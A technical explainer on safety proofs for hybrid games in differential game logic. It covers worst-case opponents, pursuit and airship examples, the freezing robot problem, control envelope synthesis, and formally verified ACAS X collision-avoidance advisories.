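# Worst-case opponents in hybrid game safety proofs: when they are too strong, and what can be assumed instead

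## What does a safety proof against an adversary establish?

A hybrid system combines discrete decisions with continuous motion. For example, the computer in a car decides many times a second whether to brake, and differential equations describe the car's motion between decisions. Trains, aircraft and mobile robots are also hybrid systems. A hybrid game is a hybrid system in which two players make the decisions separately. One player is the controller, whose safety is in question. The other is the opponent, or environment, which makes every choice that the controller does not.

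A safety proof for a hybrid game shows that the controller has a winning strategy, which is a way of choosing its moves that keeps the system safe whatever the opponent does. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) points out that testing and simulation cover only the scenarios somebody tried, whereas a proof covers every possible run of the model. Those runs include opponent behaviour that no real driver, pilot or robot would show, and a controller that has to be ready for all of it may have no winning strategy, or only one that nobody would want to use. Researchers have responded by restricting the opponent or weakening the guarantee, and either change alters what the proof establishes.

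### Two robots on a line

The standard language for such proofs is differential game logic (dGL), which André Platzer developed at Carnegie Mellon University. His *Differential Game Logic* (2015) illustrates it with two robots on a line, one of which has to stay close to the other. The game below adapts his example to collision avoidance. The controller's robot is at position x with velocity v, and a second robot is ahead of it at position y with velocity w. The robots start with equal velocities. Each can accelerate at 1 m/s², forwards or backwards, and the controller's robot must never touch the other.

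```
x < y ∧ v = w  →
  ⟨ ( (b := 1 ∩ b := −1);
      (a := 1 ∪ a := −1);
      t := 0;
      (x′ = v, v′ = a, y′ = w, w′ = b, t′ = 1 & t ≤ 1)^d
    )^× ⟩  x < y
```

In each round, the opponent first sets its acceleration b to 1 or −1, and the controller then sets its own acceleration a. A clock t starts at zero and both robots move according to the differential equations, where x′ is the rate at which x changes. The opponent decides when the movement stops, but the condition t ≤ 1 means it can last at most one second. The opponent also decides whether there is another round.

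The logic has two players, Angel and Demon. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis*, give Angel the controller's decisions and Demon those of the environment. The same convention holds from here on, even for results whose authors used the opposite one. The constructs come in pairs, one for each player:

| Angel decides | Demon decides | What happens | What it can model |
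|---|---|---|---|
| x := \* | (x := \*)^d | The player gives x any value | A choice of acceleration; a disturbance |
| x′ = f(x) & Q | (x′ = f(x) & Q)^d | The state follows the differential equation; the player picks the duration and must keep Q true throughout | A control mode that runs until the controller interrupts it; a delay before the controller can act again |
| α ∪ β | α ∩ β | The player picks one of two games | Accelerating or braking |
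| α\* | α^× | After each round the player repeats or stops, and must stop eventually | A task with an end; a control loop that has to stay safe for as long as it runs |
| ?Q | (?Q)^d | The player loses at once if Q is false | A limit on the controller; a limit on the environment |

Two constructs involve no choice. The assignment x := e gives x the value of e, and α; β plays α first and then β.

The dual operator, written as a superscript d, turns these programs into games. The game α^d is α with Angel's and Demon's choices swapped and their goals unchanged. Platzer compares this to turning a chessboard by 180 degrees. All of Demon's constructs are defined from Angel's using this operator. For instance, the choice α ∩ β is short for (α^d ∪ β^d)^d. Without the operator, Angel makes every decision, and the model is an ordinary hybrid system with one player.

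Assumptions about an opponent generally enter a game as tests. To let Demon choose any acceleration between −B and B, a modeller writes (b := \*)^d followed by the test (?(−B ≤ b ≤ B))^d. Demon may pick any number but loses immediately if it lies outside that range. Such tests need care, because if Demon cannot pass one, Angel wins by default and the proof is vacuous.

The goal x < y counts only at the end of the game, but it still requires the robots to be safe throughout, because Demon controls both the clock and the loop. If the robots touched at any instant, Demon could stop the motion at that instant, leave the loop and win. If Angel had either power, the game would be trivial, as Platzer notes for his own version, because Angel would refuse to play a round or would let every movement last zero seconds.

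### Winning regions

The formula ⟨α⟩φ is true in a state if Angel has a winning strategy from there, meaning that Angel can make the game α end in a state where φ holds, whatever Demon does. The states where ⟨α⟩φ is true form Angel's winning region. The formula [α]φ is true in a state if Demon has a winning strategy to reach φ in the same game, with each player still controlling the same choices.

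In the robot game, the winning region is x < y and v ≤ w, which means that the second robot is ahead and the controller's robot is not closing in on it.

The proof that these states are winning follows a pattern that recurs in nearly all loop proofs. One looks for an invariant, a condition that makes the state safe now and that Angel can restore after one more round. Here the condition x < y ∧ v ≤ w does the job. Suppose it holds and Angel picks a = −1. After t seconds the gap is

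(y − x) + (w − v)t + ½(b + 1)t².

Since b is at least −1, no term after the first can be negative, so the gap has not shrunk. The difference in velocity, w − v + (b + 1)t, is also still at least zero. The condition therefore holds again, and Demon cannot shrink the gap however many times it repeats the loop.

Outside the controller's winning region, Demon wins, even from some states that any observer would call safe. Suppose the controller's robot is a kilometre behind the other and gaining on it at one millimetre per second. Demon accelerates the second robot backwards as hard as the rules allow in every round. The controller can at best match that acceleration, so the gap keeps closing by at least a millimetre per second, and the robots touch within a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. By then the second robot is moving backwards at roughly 1,000 kilometres per second. The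 game allows this because its rules limit acceleration, but they don't limit top speed or restrict the second robot's goals.

Platzer proved that hybrid games are determined, meaning that from each state exactly one of the two players has a winning strategy. In symbols, [α]φ is equivalent to ¬⟨α⟩¬φ. This is stronger than saying that every finished play has one winner, since one can imagine games in which each player can forever prevent the other from winning. Hybrid games rule this out by requiring players to stop repeating eventually. In the game (x := 0 ∩ x := 1)\*, Angel wants x to be 0 and can ask for another round, but Demon chooses x := 1 every time. Angel has to stop at some point, and loses unless x was 0 at the start.

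Hybrid games are determined, so if the controller has no winning strategy from some state, the opponent has a strategy from that state that forces the collision. This does not mean that a collision is likely, or that any real opponent would play that way. A failed proof attempt does not show that the controller lacks a winning strategy, because whoever attempted the proof may have missed the right invariant. Platzer also showed that computing a winning region by working backwards from the goal, one round at a time, can take transfinitely many steps, so for some games no finite number of repetitions is enough.

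A finished proof establishes that if the starting condition holds, a winning strategy exists. It does not establish that the robot's software follows that strategy or that the model fits the world. Mitsch and colleagues put the fit between model and world outside the reach of formal verification altogether. If the second robot can in fact accelerate at 2 m/s², the proof above is still correct but does not apply to that robot.

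### The order of moves

In the robot game, the controller sees the opponent's choice before making its own. It can win by copying that choice, because setting a = b in every round keeps the velocities equal and the gap constant. It can also win by accelerating backwards in every round, whatever the opponent chooses. This second strategy is safe, but it sends the robot away from its destination at increasing speed.

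The order of moves decides the game once retreat is no longer an option. Suppose the controller's robot must also stay within two metres of the other, perhaps to relay a radio signal. The goal is now 0 < y − x < 2, and the gap starts inside these limits with equal velocities. The controller can still win by copying Demon's choice. But if the first two lines of the game are swapped, the controller has to choose first. Demon then replies with the opposite acceleration and lets the full second run, which changes the gap by one metre and leaves the robots' velocities differing by 2 m/s. In the next round Demon copies the controller's choice, so the velocity difference stays the same and the gap changes by another two metres in the same direction. The total change is three metres, which is more than the two-metre range allows. If the controller began by accelerating forwards, its robot has hit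 the other one, and if it began by accelerating backwards, its robot has lost contact.

Neither robot has gained or lost any ability between the two versions. What differs is the logical form of a round. Write ψ(a, b) for "Angel can still win after the choices a and b". If Demon moves first, Angel needs

(ψ(1, 1) ∨ ψ(−1, 1)) ∧ (ψ(1, −1) ∨ ψ(−1, −1)),

a good answer to each of Demon's moves. If Angel moves first, the requirement becomes

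(ψ(1, 1) ∧ ψ(1, −1)) ∨ (ψ(−1, 1) ∧ ψ(−1, −1)),

a single move that survives both replies. The second condition implies the first, since a controller that sees the opponent's move is free to ignore it. Real robots often decide at the same moment, which dGL does not represent directly because its players take turns. A modeller who makes the controller go first therefore errs on the safe side.

The same choice arises in aircraft models. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) studies a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In the general form of the game, the pilot of the protected aircraft picks a vertical acceleration first, and the intruder then picks its own. A proof for that order covers an intruder that reacts to the pilot's choice in the worst possible way.

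### Why treat a harmless opponent as hostile?

Some hybrid games involve real rivals, such as two teams of robots playing football, but most safety proofs do not. Platzer distinguishes true competition from "analytic competition", in which the analyst assumes that the players might compete because that is the worst case. Analytic competition applies even when two robots simply do not know each other's objectives. If one has no information about how the other works, the only safe assumption is that the other may do anything it physically can.

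Designers assume an adversary because they do not know how the other agent works, not because they think it is hostile. In an example from Platzer's *Lecture Notes on Hybrid Systems & Games* (2013), students program a robot that shares its space with a "roguebot" controlled by someone else. The roguebot may well be trying to stay safe too, but the students do not know how it works. If their robot causes a collision by making a move that was bad for the roguebot, their robot must still be redesigned.

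Even if everyone knew that no pilot wanted a collision, one could still happen. Cleaveland and colleagues accept that no intruder tries to hit another aircraft, but they worry that two pilots who both want to avoid a collision may choose conflicting manoeuvres. They cite the 2002 crash at Überlingen, where two aircraft collided although their onboard collision avoidance systems had issued instructions to both. Earlier proofs about ACAS X covered only intruders flying straight at constant speed, so they left out this kind of interference.

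Demon also makes choices that no particular agent controls. In the robot game it decides when each movement ends, although no robot controls time. Platzer describes this as a common modelling device. The controller has no reason to expect favourable timing, so the model lets the opponent choose it. One Demon can likewise represent several independent agents. In *Three-player Differential Game Logic*, Butte (2026) studies games in which three players have their own goals and may form coalitions, and shows that even the logic of these games reduces to that of two-player games.

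Butte and Platzer (2025), in *Semi-Competitive Differential Game Logic*, object that a pilot trying to avoid a collision does not face an intruder with the opposite goal, and that proofs that assume otherwise give "safe but unnecessarily conservative results". Conservatism here means the caution a proof requires beyond what the opponent's actual behaviour makes necessary. Cleaveland and colleagues answer in part that a winning strategy reacts to what the intruder actually does, so the protected aircraft needs less extreme manoeuvres when the other pilot helps. But this does not enlarge the winning region, which depends on the worst permitted reply, however rarely it occurs. The robot that gains a millimetre per second from a kilometre away is still outside the region, even if the robot ahead has never reversed.

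### Two kinds of guarantee

A robust guarantee means that no collision occurs, whatever the opponent does within its allowed moves. The ACAS X proofs give such a guarantee by showing that the protected aircraft can stay clear as long as the intruder keeps within the model's limits on its manoeuvres.

A blame-based guarantee rules out only the collisions that are the controller's fault. Mitsch and colleagues use this kind of guarantee for ground robots among moving obstacles. They assume little more about the obstacles than a top speed, and call a robot safe if "no collision can ever happen where the robot is to blame".

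## When does a worst-case opponent leave the controller with no winning strategy?

In some games, the controller has no winning strategy from any state. In others, it can win only if it starts with plenty of room, or only by not moving.

### A faster pursuer

Suppose the controller's vehicle, at position x, drives along a line at up to 10 m/s. A pursuer, at position y, starts 20 metres behind it and can drive at up to 12 m/s. The controller must keep y < x.

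```
y < x  →
  ⟨ ( (w := *)^d; (?(0 ≤ w ≤ 12))^d;
      v := *; ?(0 ≤ v ≤ 10);
      t := 0;
      (x′ = v, y′ = w, t′ = 1 & t ≤ 1)^d
    )^× ⟩  y < x
```

In each round the pursuer picks a speed w, the controller sees it and picks a speed v, and both hold their speeds for up to one second. The vehicles can change speed instantly, which keeps the arithmetic short.

The pursuer wins by driving at 12 m/s in every round and letting each round last the full second. Whatever the controller does, the gap shrinks by at least 2 metres per round, so the pursuer closes 20 metres within 10 seconds. A longer head start only delays the collision, to at most 500 seconds for a gap of one kilometre. The controller's winning region is therefore empty. The controller would also lose on an open plane, because a pursuer that keeps steering straight at it still closes the distance by at least 2 m/s.

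Hybrid games are determined, meaning that from each state exactly one player has a winning strategy. In this game the pursuer has one from every state, so no proof technique can show that the controller wins. In harder games, an engineer who keeps failing to find an invariant can look for the opponent's winning strategy instead.

The same argument applies to any car that shares a road with a faster one. If the driver of the faster car may do anything the engine allows, including never braking, no control software can guarantee that the cars won't collide. Any proof that seems to guarantee this must assume something about the other drivers.

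One such assumption is a limit on how long the encounter lasts. Add a second clock s that starts at zero before the loop and never resets, and require s ≤ 5 while the vehicles move. The controller can now drive at 10 m/s throughout and lose at most 2 metres per second for five seconds, so it wins if the gap at the start exceeds 10 metres. If the gap is 10 metres or less, the pursuer drives at full speed for five seconds and reaches it. The invariant behind the proof is

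x − y > 2(5 − s),

which means that the gap is larger than anything the pursuer can still make up. When the controller drives at 10 m/s, the left side falls by at most 2 metres per second and the right side falls by exactly that much, so the inequality stays true. The original gap of 20 metres is now safe. However, the time limit has to come from a fact about the world, such as a pursuer whose battery will run out.

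### Winning only with enough room

*Differential Hybrid Games* (Platzer, 2015) extends dGL to games in which both players steer continuously. Its example is an airship that has to avoid an obstacle. The propeller can move the airship in any direction at a speed of up to p, a steady wind carries it at velocity v, and turbulence pushes it in any direction at a speed of up to r. Turbulence changes too quickly to predict, so the controller has to choose a propeller direction before the direction of the turbulence is known.

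If the turbulence is stronger than the propeller (r > p), the airship cannot steer at all. If the propeller is stronger than wind and turbulence combined (p > |v| + r), it can overcome both. In between, the airship can influence its course but cannot hold its position against the wind, so it has to start turning early enough.

Platzer's values, propeller speed p = 3/4 and turbulence r = 1/2, show how early is "early enough". Suppose a wind of speed 1 blows the airship straight towards an obstacle of radius 1. Worst-case turbulence opposes the propeller, which leaves the airship a net speed of 1/4 in a direction of its choice. The airship can then turn its course away from the wind direction by at most an angle whose sine is 1/4, so it misses the obstacle only if it starts at least 4 units from the obstacle's centre. In general the required distance is c|v|/(p − r), where c is the obstacle's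 radius and |v| is the wind speed. If the turbulence rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the distance grows from 4 to 20. As r approaches p, the distance grows without limit, and the winning region shrinks until the controller has no winning strategy.

The opponent in this game can also change the wind and replace the obstacle from time to time. If it could put the new obstacle anywhere, it would win by putting it directly in front of the airship. Platzer therefore makes the opponent pass a test that requires a minimum distance between the airship and each new obstacle, so the guarantee covers only airships that notice obstacles in time.

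### The freezing robot

Even when a winning strategy exists, it can be useless. Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a footpath 3 metres wide. It moves at 0.5 m/s, so crossing takes 6 seconds, and it cannot stop or reverse once it has set off. The proof assumes only that pedestrians walk no faster than 1.5 m/s. A pedestrian can cover 9 metres while the robot is crossing, so the robot may set off only when nobody is within 9 metres of its route. On a busy path somebody is always that close, so the robot can avoid every collision only by waiting forever.

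The robot has a winning strategy from the side of the path if its only goal is to avoid collisions. If it must also reach the other side, it has no winning strategy for as long as the path stays busy.

Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes it for robots moving through crowds. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planning software finds that "all forward paths are unsafe", and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) adds that a feasible path typically exists in these situations.

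Worst-case assumptions block paths quickly. Suppose people stand on a grid one metre apart and each may walk at 1 m/s in any direction. After 0.71 seconds, somebody could have reached any point on the floor. If they stand two metres apart, it takes 1.4 seconds. Software that looks for a path guaranteed to stay clear for five seconds will not find one in either crowd. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) calls this effect an uncertainty explosion, in which overly cautious predictions about many people combine to block every movement.

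A winning strategy in a hybrid game is less pessimistic than a path fixed in advance, because the controller can react to what people do. Even so, stopping in the middle of a crowd is not safe if pedestrians may do anything, because one of them can walk into the stationary robot. Stopping there wins only if the proof rules out such behaviour or does not count collisions with a stationary robot as safety violations, and either choice weakens the original guarantee.

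Trautman and Krause argue that better predictions would not solve the problem, because freezing has little to do with the predictions for individual people or the uncertainty about them. Fan and colleagues explain that even a robot that knew everybody's exact future path would choose a highly evasive manoeuvre if it did not expect anyone to make room. Trautman concludes from experiments and theoretical arguments that robots need a model of cooperation to move safely and efficiently through dense crowds.

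*Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2024) illustrates the point with a robot and a pedestrian who approach a door from opposite sides. The door is wide enough for both. If the robot predicts the pedestrian's path before planning its own, it expects the pedestrian to walk straight through the middle, so it swerves out of the way. A real pedestrian would probably have moved over. The paper calls this case study anecdotal, and it demonstrates a mechanism without showing how common it is. The paper also cites experiments in which robots' performance became three times worse at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, although the robots did not freeze until the density reached 0.55. Excessive caution can therefore reduce performance well before a robot freezes.

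Engineers can also try to keep the robot out of places where it would freeze. Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) do this with *Frozone*, which tracks pedestrians, predicts where the robot would get stuck and steers it around that zone, without assuming that anyone cooperates. They aim to reduce how often the robot freezes at densities of up to one person per square metre. They say that beyond a certain density, it is hard to eliminate freezing without human cooperation.

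### Hopeless game or weak proof?

If an analysis permits a robot only to wait, the game may require that caution, or the analysis may have missed safer ways to move. Control envelopes, which are families of safe control solutions, make it possible to distinguish these cases. At each decision, an envelope gives the controller a set of allowed moves, and the controller can choose among them for other reasons, such as saving fuel.

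In the five-second pursuit, always driving at 10 m/s is one winning strategy, but the envelope is much larger. Let g be the current gap and T the time left, with at least one second to go. The next round can last a full second, and afterwards the gap must still exceed 2(T − 1). After the pursuer has chosen w, the controller may therefore choose any speed up to 10 m/s that satisfies

v > w − 2 − (g − 2T).

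If the pursuer is moving at 12 m/s with five seconds left and the gap is 20 metres, the controller can safely drive at any speed above zero for the next second. If the gap is 12 metres, it has to drive faster than 8 m/s.

Kabra and colleagues represent envelopes by subvalue maps. A subvalue map assigns a formula to each part of the game, and the formula must be true only in states from which the controller can still win the rest. The controller may make a move if it leads to a state where the formula for the next part is true. A correct map can still be too strict. In the five-second pursuit, the starting condition x − y > 15 is true only in winning states, but it excludes gaps between 10 and 15 metres, from which the controller can also win. A map can also forbid every move when a winning one exists. Kabra and colleagues therefore define inductive subvalue maps, which satisfy extra conditions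 that rule this out.

For every game, one can also construct a maximal map, which assigns to each part of the game the exact region from which the controller can win the rest. Provably, no inductive map is more permissive, so the maximal map allows every move that keeps a win possible. If it allows a robot only to wait, the game requires waiting, and a better analysis of the same game won't find another safe move.

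The maximal map usually can't be used in practice, because its formulas contain whole games and no algorithm can decide in general whether such a formula is true in a given state. Kabra and colleagues' synthesis algorithm therefore uses only inequalities between polynomials, joined by "and", "or" and "not", which a computer can check quickly while the system is running. The algorithm works backwards from the goal. At each loop it guesses an invariant, computes the map for the loop's body and checks the guess. One way to guess is to replace many rounds with a single long one that imitates their worst case. In the pursuit, this would be one uninterrupted chase for the remaining T seconds, which gives the correct condition g > 2T. Other guesses may be safe but too cautious.

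Running the same algorithm for the opponent, with a collision as the goal, can show whether unnecessary caution remains. Suppose the controller's map covers starting gaps above 15 metres and the opponent's map covers gaps up to 10 metres. Neither covers gaps between 10 and 15 metres, so at least one map is too strict, and more work may extend it. If the controller's map instead covers every gap above 10 metres, the two maps together cover all states, and neither can grow because the players cannot both win from the same state. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues had already used a criterion of this kind in CESAR, an earlier tool for hybrid systems.

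One of Kabra and colleagues' examples shows what a permissive envelope allows beyond standing still. A surgeon pushes on a robotic tool, and the controller scales the resulting motion by a factor of zero or more to keep the tool on the safe side of a plane. A factor of zero always wins because the tool doesn't move, but no surgeon could operate that way. Before setting the factor, the controller in their model learns how the force is changing, so it can work out how far the tool might travel towards the plane before the next decision. It has to choose zero only if the tool is already touching the plane and the force would push it across.

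The algorithm solved five new problems, taking 21 to 233 seconds on each. The problems involved the surgical tool, a train, a vehicle that must keep changing direction, a robot that must reach a target, and a car that follows another car on a highway. Neither CESAR nor NYCS, another tool for hybrid games, solved any of them. NYCS needs a specific number for every parameter, whereas Kabra and colleagues' envelopes hold for all values of parameters such as braking force. On CESAR's own benchmarks, the algorithm and CESAR took about the same time.

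NYCS did better than Kabra and colleagues' implementation when the parameters were fixed. They generated 25 problems in which a quadcopter has to reach a safe area between randomly placed obstacles. The quadcopter constantly flies forward and chooses between up and down, and it must keep to each choice for one second. NYCS solved all 25 problems, while their implementation solved 17 and timed out after 20 minutes on the other 8. There is little evidence about games against other drivers or pilots, because only one of the five new problems, the highway problem, has another vehicle as the opponent.

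An envelope does not force the controller to finish a task. In a loop that the controller may repeat, the envelope can allow another round as long as some way to finish remains, so the controller could put off finishing indefinitely without violating the envelope. Kabra and colleagues described the guarantee as never losing when they presented the work in October 2026, and a frozen robot can meet that standard.

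Harder problems need better guesses at the formulas. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-5 propose formulas, which conventional provers then checked. A wrong guess wastes time but cannot produce an incorrect envelope. This method found envelopes for four of five difficult problems, whereas the earlier tool had found none.

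In one of the solved problems, a forest department has to keep predators and prey above minimum numbers. It can only add animals, and it never knows how long it will wait before it can add more. The user asked for a strategy that brings both populations to their equilibrium, where they stay constant however long the wait. The resulting envelope works only if neither population starts above its equilibrium. This limit comes from the requested strategy, not from the game. Populations slightly above equilibrium move in a cycle around it, and if the whole cycle stays above the minimums, the department can win by adding nothing.

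### Fewer moves or a weaker goal

If the controller has no winning strategy, the only remedy is to change the game. In the pursuit, a stronger motor would help the controller. When the controller's abilities are fixed, the remaining options are to give the opponent fewer moves or the controller a weaker goal, neither of which can shrink the winning region.

Write W(α, X) for the states from which the controller can make the game α end in the set X. If the opponent chooses between α and β, the controller has to be able to win both:

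W(α ∩ β, X) = W(α, X) ∩ W(β, X).

Taking β away from the opponent leaves W(α, X), which contains everything that was in the intersection and possibly more. A test for the opponent works in a similar way. From Platzer's definitions it follows that

W((?Q)^d, X) = X ∪ {states where Q is false}.

At that point, the controller wins from the states in X and, because of the test, also from any state where the opponent fails it.

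Platzer proves a monotonicity rule for goals: if X is contained in Y, then W(α, X) is contained in W(α, Y). A strategy that always ends the game in X also always ends it in Y, so it still works when the goal is relaxed from X to Y. The rule also shows that restricting the opponent in one part of a game cannot hurt the controller in the whole game. In α; β, the controller must use α to reach a state from which it wins β. Restricting the opponent in β can only add such states, which gives the controller a weaker goal in α. The same reasoning covers loops.

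The pursuit game shows how different the effects can be:

| Change to the original pursuit | Gaps from which the controller wins |
|---|---|
| No change | None |
| The pursuer's top speed is 11 m/s | None |
| The pursuer's top speed is 10 m/s | All |
| The encounter lasts at most 5 seconds | More than 10 metres |
| The pursuer's top speed is 11 m/s and the encounter lasts at most 5 seconds | More than 5 metres |
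| Contact is acceptable if the pursuer is at most 2 m/s faster | All |

A restriction on the opponent helps only if it removes the moves that beat the controller. Slowing the pursuer from 12 to 11 m/s does not help, because it still catches the controller eventually. For the same reason, perfect predictions do not get a frozen robot moving. They limit each pedestrian to a single path, but the pedestrian may never make room on that path. Proofs for aircraft limit the intruder's acceleration, which does help.

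In the last row of the table, the pursuer keeps all its moves and only the goal changes. The controller drives at 10 m/s, so any collision happens at a relative speed of 2 m/s or less. Proofs for ground robots often weaken the goal in another way, by allowing collisions that are not the robot's fault.

Monotonicity also means that strengthening the controller's goal can shrink its winning region but never enlarge it. The delivery robot's goal becomes stronger if it must reach the other side as well as avoid collisions. If the robot and the busy path stay the same, its designers can get it across only by assuming more about the pedestrians or by accepting some collisions.

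## What can be proved once the opponent's acceleration is bounded?

An encounter between two aircraft becomes a game that the controller can win once the opponent's vertical acceleration is limited. The proofs about ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration developed, show how much can be proved with such a limit and what the drawbacks of assuming it are.

ACAS X tracks the position and velocity of nearby aircraft to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Its instructions to the pilot, called advisories, concern only vertical speed, for example "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or faster" or "do not descend". Aviation engineers call the protected aircraft the ownship and the other the intruder.

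ACAS X chooses its advisories from a table of scores. The designers computed the scores with a large penalty for each near collision and a small one for each alert, which balances safety against disturbing the pilot. The table divides the possible encounters into 29,212,664 regions, too many for a direct proof to be practical. The proofs instead establish the positions and speeds at which each advisory is safe. Anyone can then check whether the table issues the advisory only in those situations.

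### An intruder that flies straight

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, assumed that the intruder keeps a constant speed and direction. They calculated how low the ownship could be if its pilot obeys a climb advisory as weakly as possible. ACAS X assumes that the pilot accelerates towards the advised climb rate at a_lo or more, where a_lo is usually a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity (g/4).

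Let v be the ownship's climb rate relative to the intruder, and u the rate that the advisory requires. On the lowest path, the ownship gains

vt + ½ a_lo t²

feet on the intruder in t seconds, until its climb rate reaches u. It then continues in a straight line at that rate. The advisory is safe if, at every future moment, the intruder is either more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below this path. Descents work the same way with the directions reversed.

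For example, suppose two aircraft fly level towards each other at the same altitude, closing at 1,000 feet per second. ACAS X advises the ownship to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. Accelerating at g/4, or about 8 ft/s², the ownship reaches that rate after 3.1 seconds and has climbed 100 feet after 5.6 seconds. The advisory is safe if the intruder takes longer than that to come within 500 feet horizontally, so the aircraft must start at least about 6,050 feet apart.

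The theorem covers every pilot who complies with the advisory, including one who climbs much harder than necessary. But it does not apply if the intruder manoeuvres. In the example, if the intruder starts climbing at the same moment and rate as the ownship, the two aircraft stay at the same altitude and collide.

Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues analysed accelerating aircraft in *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics* and used their method to evaluate the final version of ACAS X. However, Cleaveland and colleagues point out that the method requires knowing the intruder's full sequence of manoeuvres in advance, which no pilot does.

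### An intruder that climbs and descends

Cleaveland and colleagues make the intruder a player. Its vertical acceleration a_i may take any value between −c and c, while the ownship's acceleration a_o may lie between −a_max and a_max. With Angel as the ownship, their game looks like this:

```
a_max ≥ a_lo + c ∧ safe  →
  ⟨ ( ( ?true ∩ ((w := 1 ∩ w := −1); (u := *)^d; (?safe)^d) );
      a_o := *; ?(−a_max ≤ a_o ≤ a_max);
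      ( (a_i := *)^d; (?(−c < a_i < c))^d;
        (r′ = −s, h′ = −v, v′ = a_o − a_i)^d
      )^×
    )^× ⟩  |r| > 500 ∨ |h| > 100
```

Here r is the horizontal distance, s is the speed at which it shrinks, and h is the intruder's height above the ownship. The formula "safe" is the condition from the earlier model for an advisory with direction w (1 for up, −1 for down) and target rate u.

At the start of each round, Demon either leaves the current advisory in force or issues a new one, which must pass the test. ACAS X is there to help the ownship, but Demon makes this choice so that the proof covers every advisory that passes the test. If Angel chose the advisory, the proof would show only that one good advisory exists.

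Angel then picks the ownship's acceleration, a_o. Next, Demon picks the intruder's acceleration, a_i, and how long the aircraft fly, and can repeat both choices any number of times before Angel's next turn. The ownship therefore has to keep one acceleration while the intruder can keep changing its own. Cleaveland and colleagues chose this order because ACAS X does not track the intruder's acceleration.

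The ownship can still win. Suppose the advisory is to climb. The relative climb rate v changes at a_o − a_i, and a_i is always less than c. If the ownship accelerates at a_lo + c, then

a_o − a_i > (a_lo + c) − c = a_lo,

so it gains height on the intruder at least as quickly as in the earlier model. Once the relative climb rate has reached u, an acceleration of c is enough to stop it from falling. The ownship never drops below the lowest path, and the same advisories are safe from the same positions as before. In the example, a distance of 6,050 feet is still sufficient.

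The intruder's acceleration bound, c, affects how hard the ownship has to accelerate. Jeannin and colleagues give g/2 as the usual limit for an aircraft. With a_lo = g/4, c can therefore be at most g/4. For stronger advisories, such as one to increase the climb to 2,500 feet per minute, the assumed a_lo is g/3, so c can be at most g/6.

The theorem holds for any positive a_lo, so it covers any intruder that is less manoeuvrable than the ownship. If the intruder has c = 3g/8, the ownship can still out-accelerate it by g/8. The climb in the example then takes 7.1 seconds instead of 5.6, so the advisory has to come earlier. If the intruder is strictly more manoeuvrable than the ownship, Cleaveland and colleagues accept that no strategy can guarantee an escape.

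Knowing the intruder's acceleration would not reduce the a_max that the ownship needs, because an intruder that climbs as hard as it can would still force the ownship to accelerate at a_lo + c. It would help in ordinary encounters. If the intruder flies straight, an ownship that could see and respond to every change in the intruder's acceleration would need only a_lo, while one without that information has to accelerate at a_lo + c, which is twice as hard if a_lo and c are both g/4.

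Demon also decides when Angel may choose again, so Angel's first choice has to be safe even if Angel never gets another turn. An ownship that accelerated upward at g/2 for ten seconds against a straight-flying intruder would be climbing at more than 9,600 feet per minute, although the advisory required only 1,500. This is safe in the game, which has no ground and no maximum climb rate. If Angel gets another turn, the ownship can reduce its acceleration to c once it has reached the target rate. Reaching that rate takes about three seconds if the intruder accelerates upward at g/4, and about one second if it accelerates downward at g/4.

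The game also gives a weaker guarantee about the pilot. Any pilot who complied was safe in the earlier model, but in the game Angel chooses a_o, so the theorem shows only that a safe choice exists. A pilot who accelerates at g/4, as ACAS X assumes, gains almost nothing on an intruder that accelerates nearly as hard in the same direction. She also has to watch her climb rate relative to the intruder, but the advisory gives her a rate relative to the ground. ACAS X calculates the ground rate from the relative rate when it issues the advisory, so the ground rate becomes outdated if the intruder then changes its climb rate.

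### An intruder that changes course

In a separate game, the intruder controls s, the speed at which the horizontal distance shrinks. It can turn or change speed at any moment, as long as s stays between 0 and a limit v_max. It does not accelerate vertically, and the ownship cannot turn.

If s were constant, the ownship would know when the intruder was going to pass. Now the intruder can arrive at any time after

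(r − 500) / v_max

seconds, and the ownship has to be clear of it from then on. Suppose v_max is 1,000 feet per second but the intruder is currently approaching at only 500. If it kept that speed, the climb in the example would be safe from about 3,280 feet away. Because it may speed up, the aircraft must be 6,050 feet apart. The intruder may also slow down, so an advisory is no longer safe if it allows the ownship to return to the intruder's altitude soon after the expected time of passing.

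As it does against a straight-flying intruder, the ownship accelerates at a_lo until it reaches the target rate, then holds that rate. It therefore needs more acceleration when the intruder can maneuver vertically and more distance when the intruder can maneuver horizontally.

Cleaveland and colleagues assume that s is never negative, which means the intruder cannot turn around. This prevents the intruder from chasing the ownship or spiraling up and down around it. The assumption matters most after the aircraft have passed each other, because the distance between them can then no longer shrink. Every advisory is therefore safe, and the ownship can return to its old altitude. If the intruder could turn back, the ownship would have to keep its height advantage for as long as the intruder stayed in the area.

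### Why safe advisories come too early

In all these games, an advisory counts as safe only if the pilot could follow it forever. When Jeannin and colleagues presented their first results to the designers and engineers of ACAS X, they learned that this standard was too restrictive in practice.

Suppose the two aircraft in the example are 40,000 feet apart. The advisory "do not descend" fails the test, because a pilot who obeys it by flying level will collide with the intruder about 40 seconds later. To pass, an advisory has to make the ownship climb or descend immediately. Yet a climb started more than half a minute later would still be safe, and by then the intruder may have turned away.

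Cleaveland and colleagues warn that frequent strong advisories distract pilots and may lead them to ignore the system. ACAS X therefore often stays silent at first or issues a mild advisory such as "do not descend", and escalates only if the danger grows. Many of these early decisions look like errors under the stricter standard, but the designers regarded such counterexamples as false alarms.

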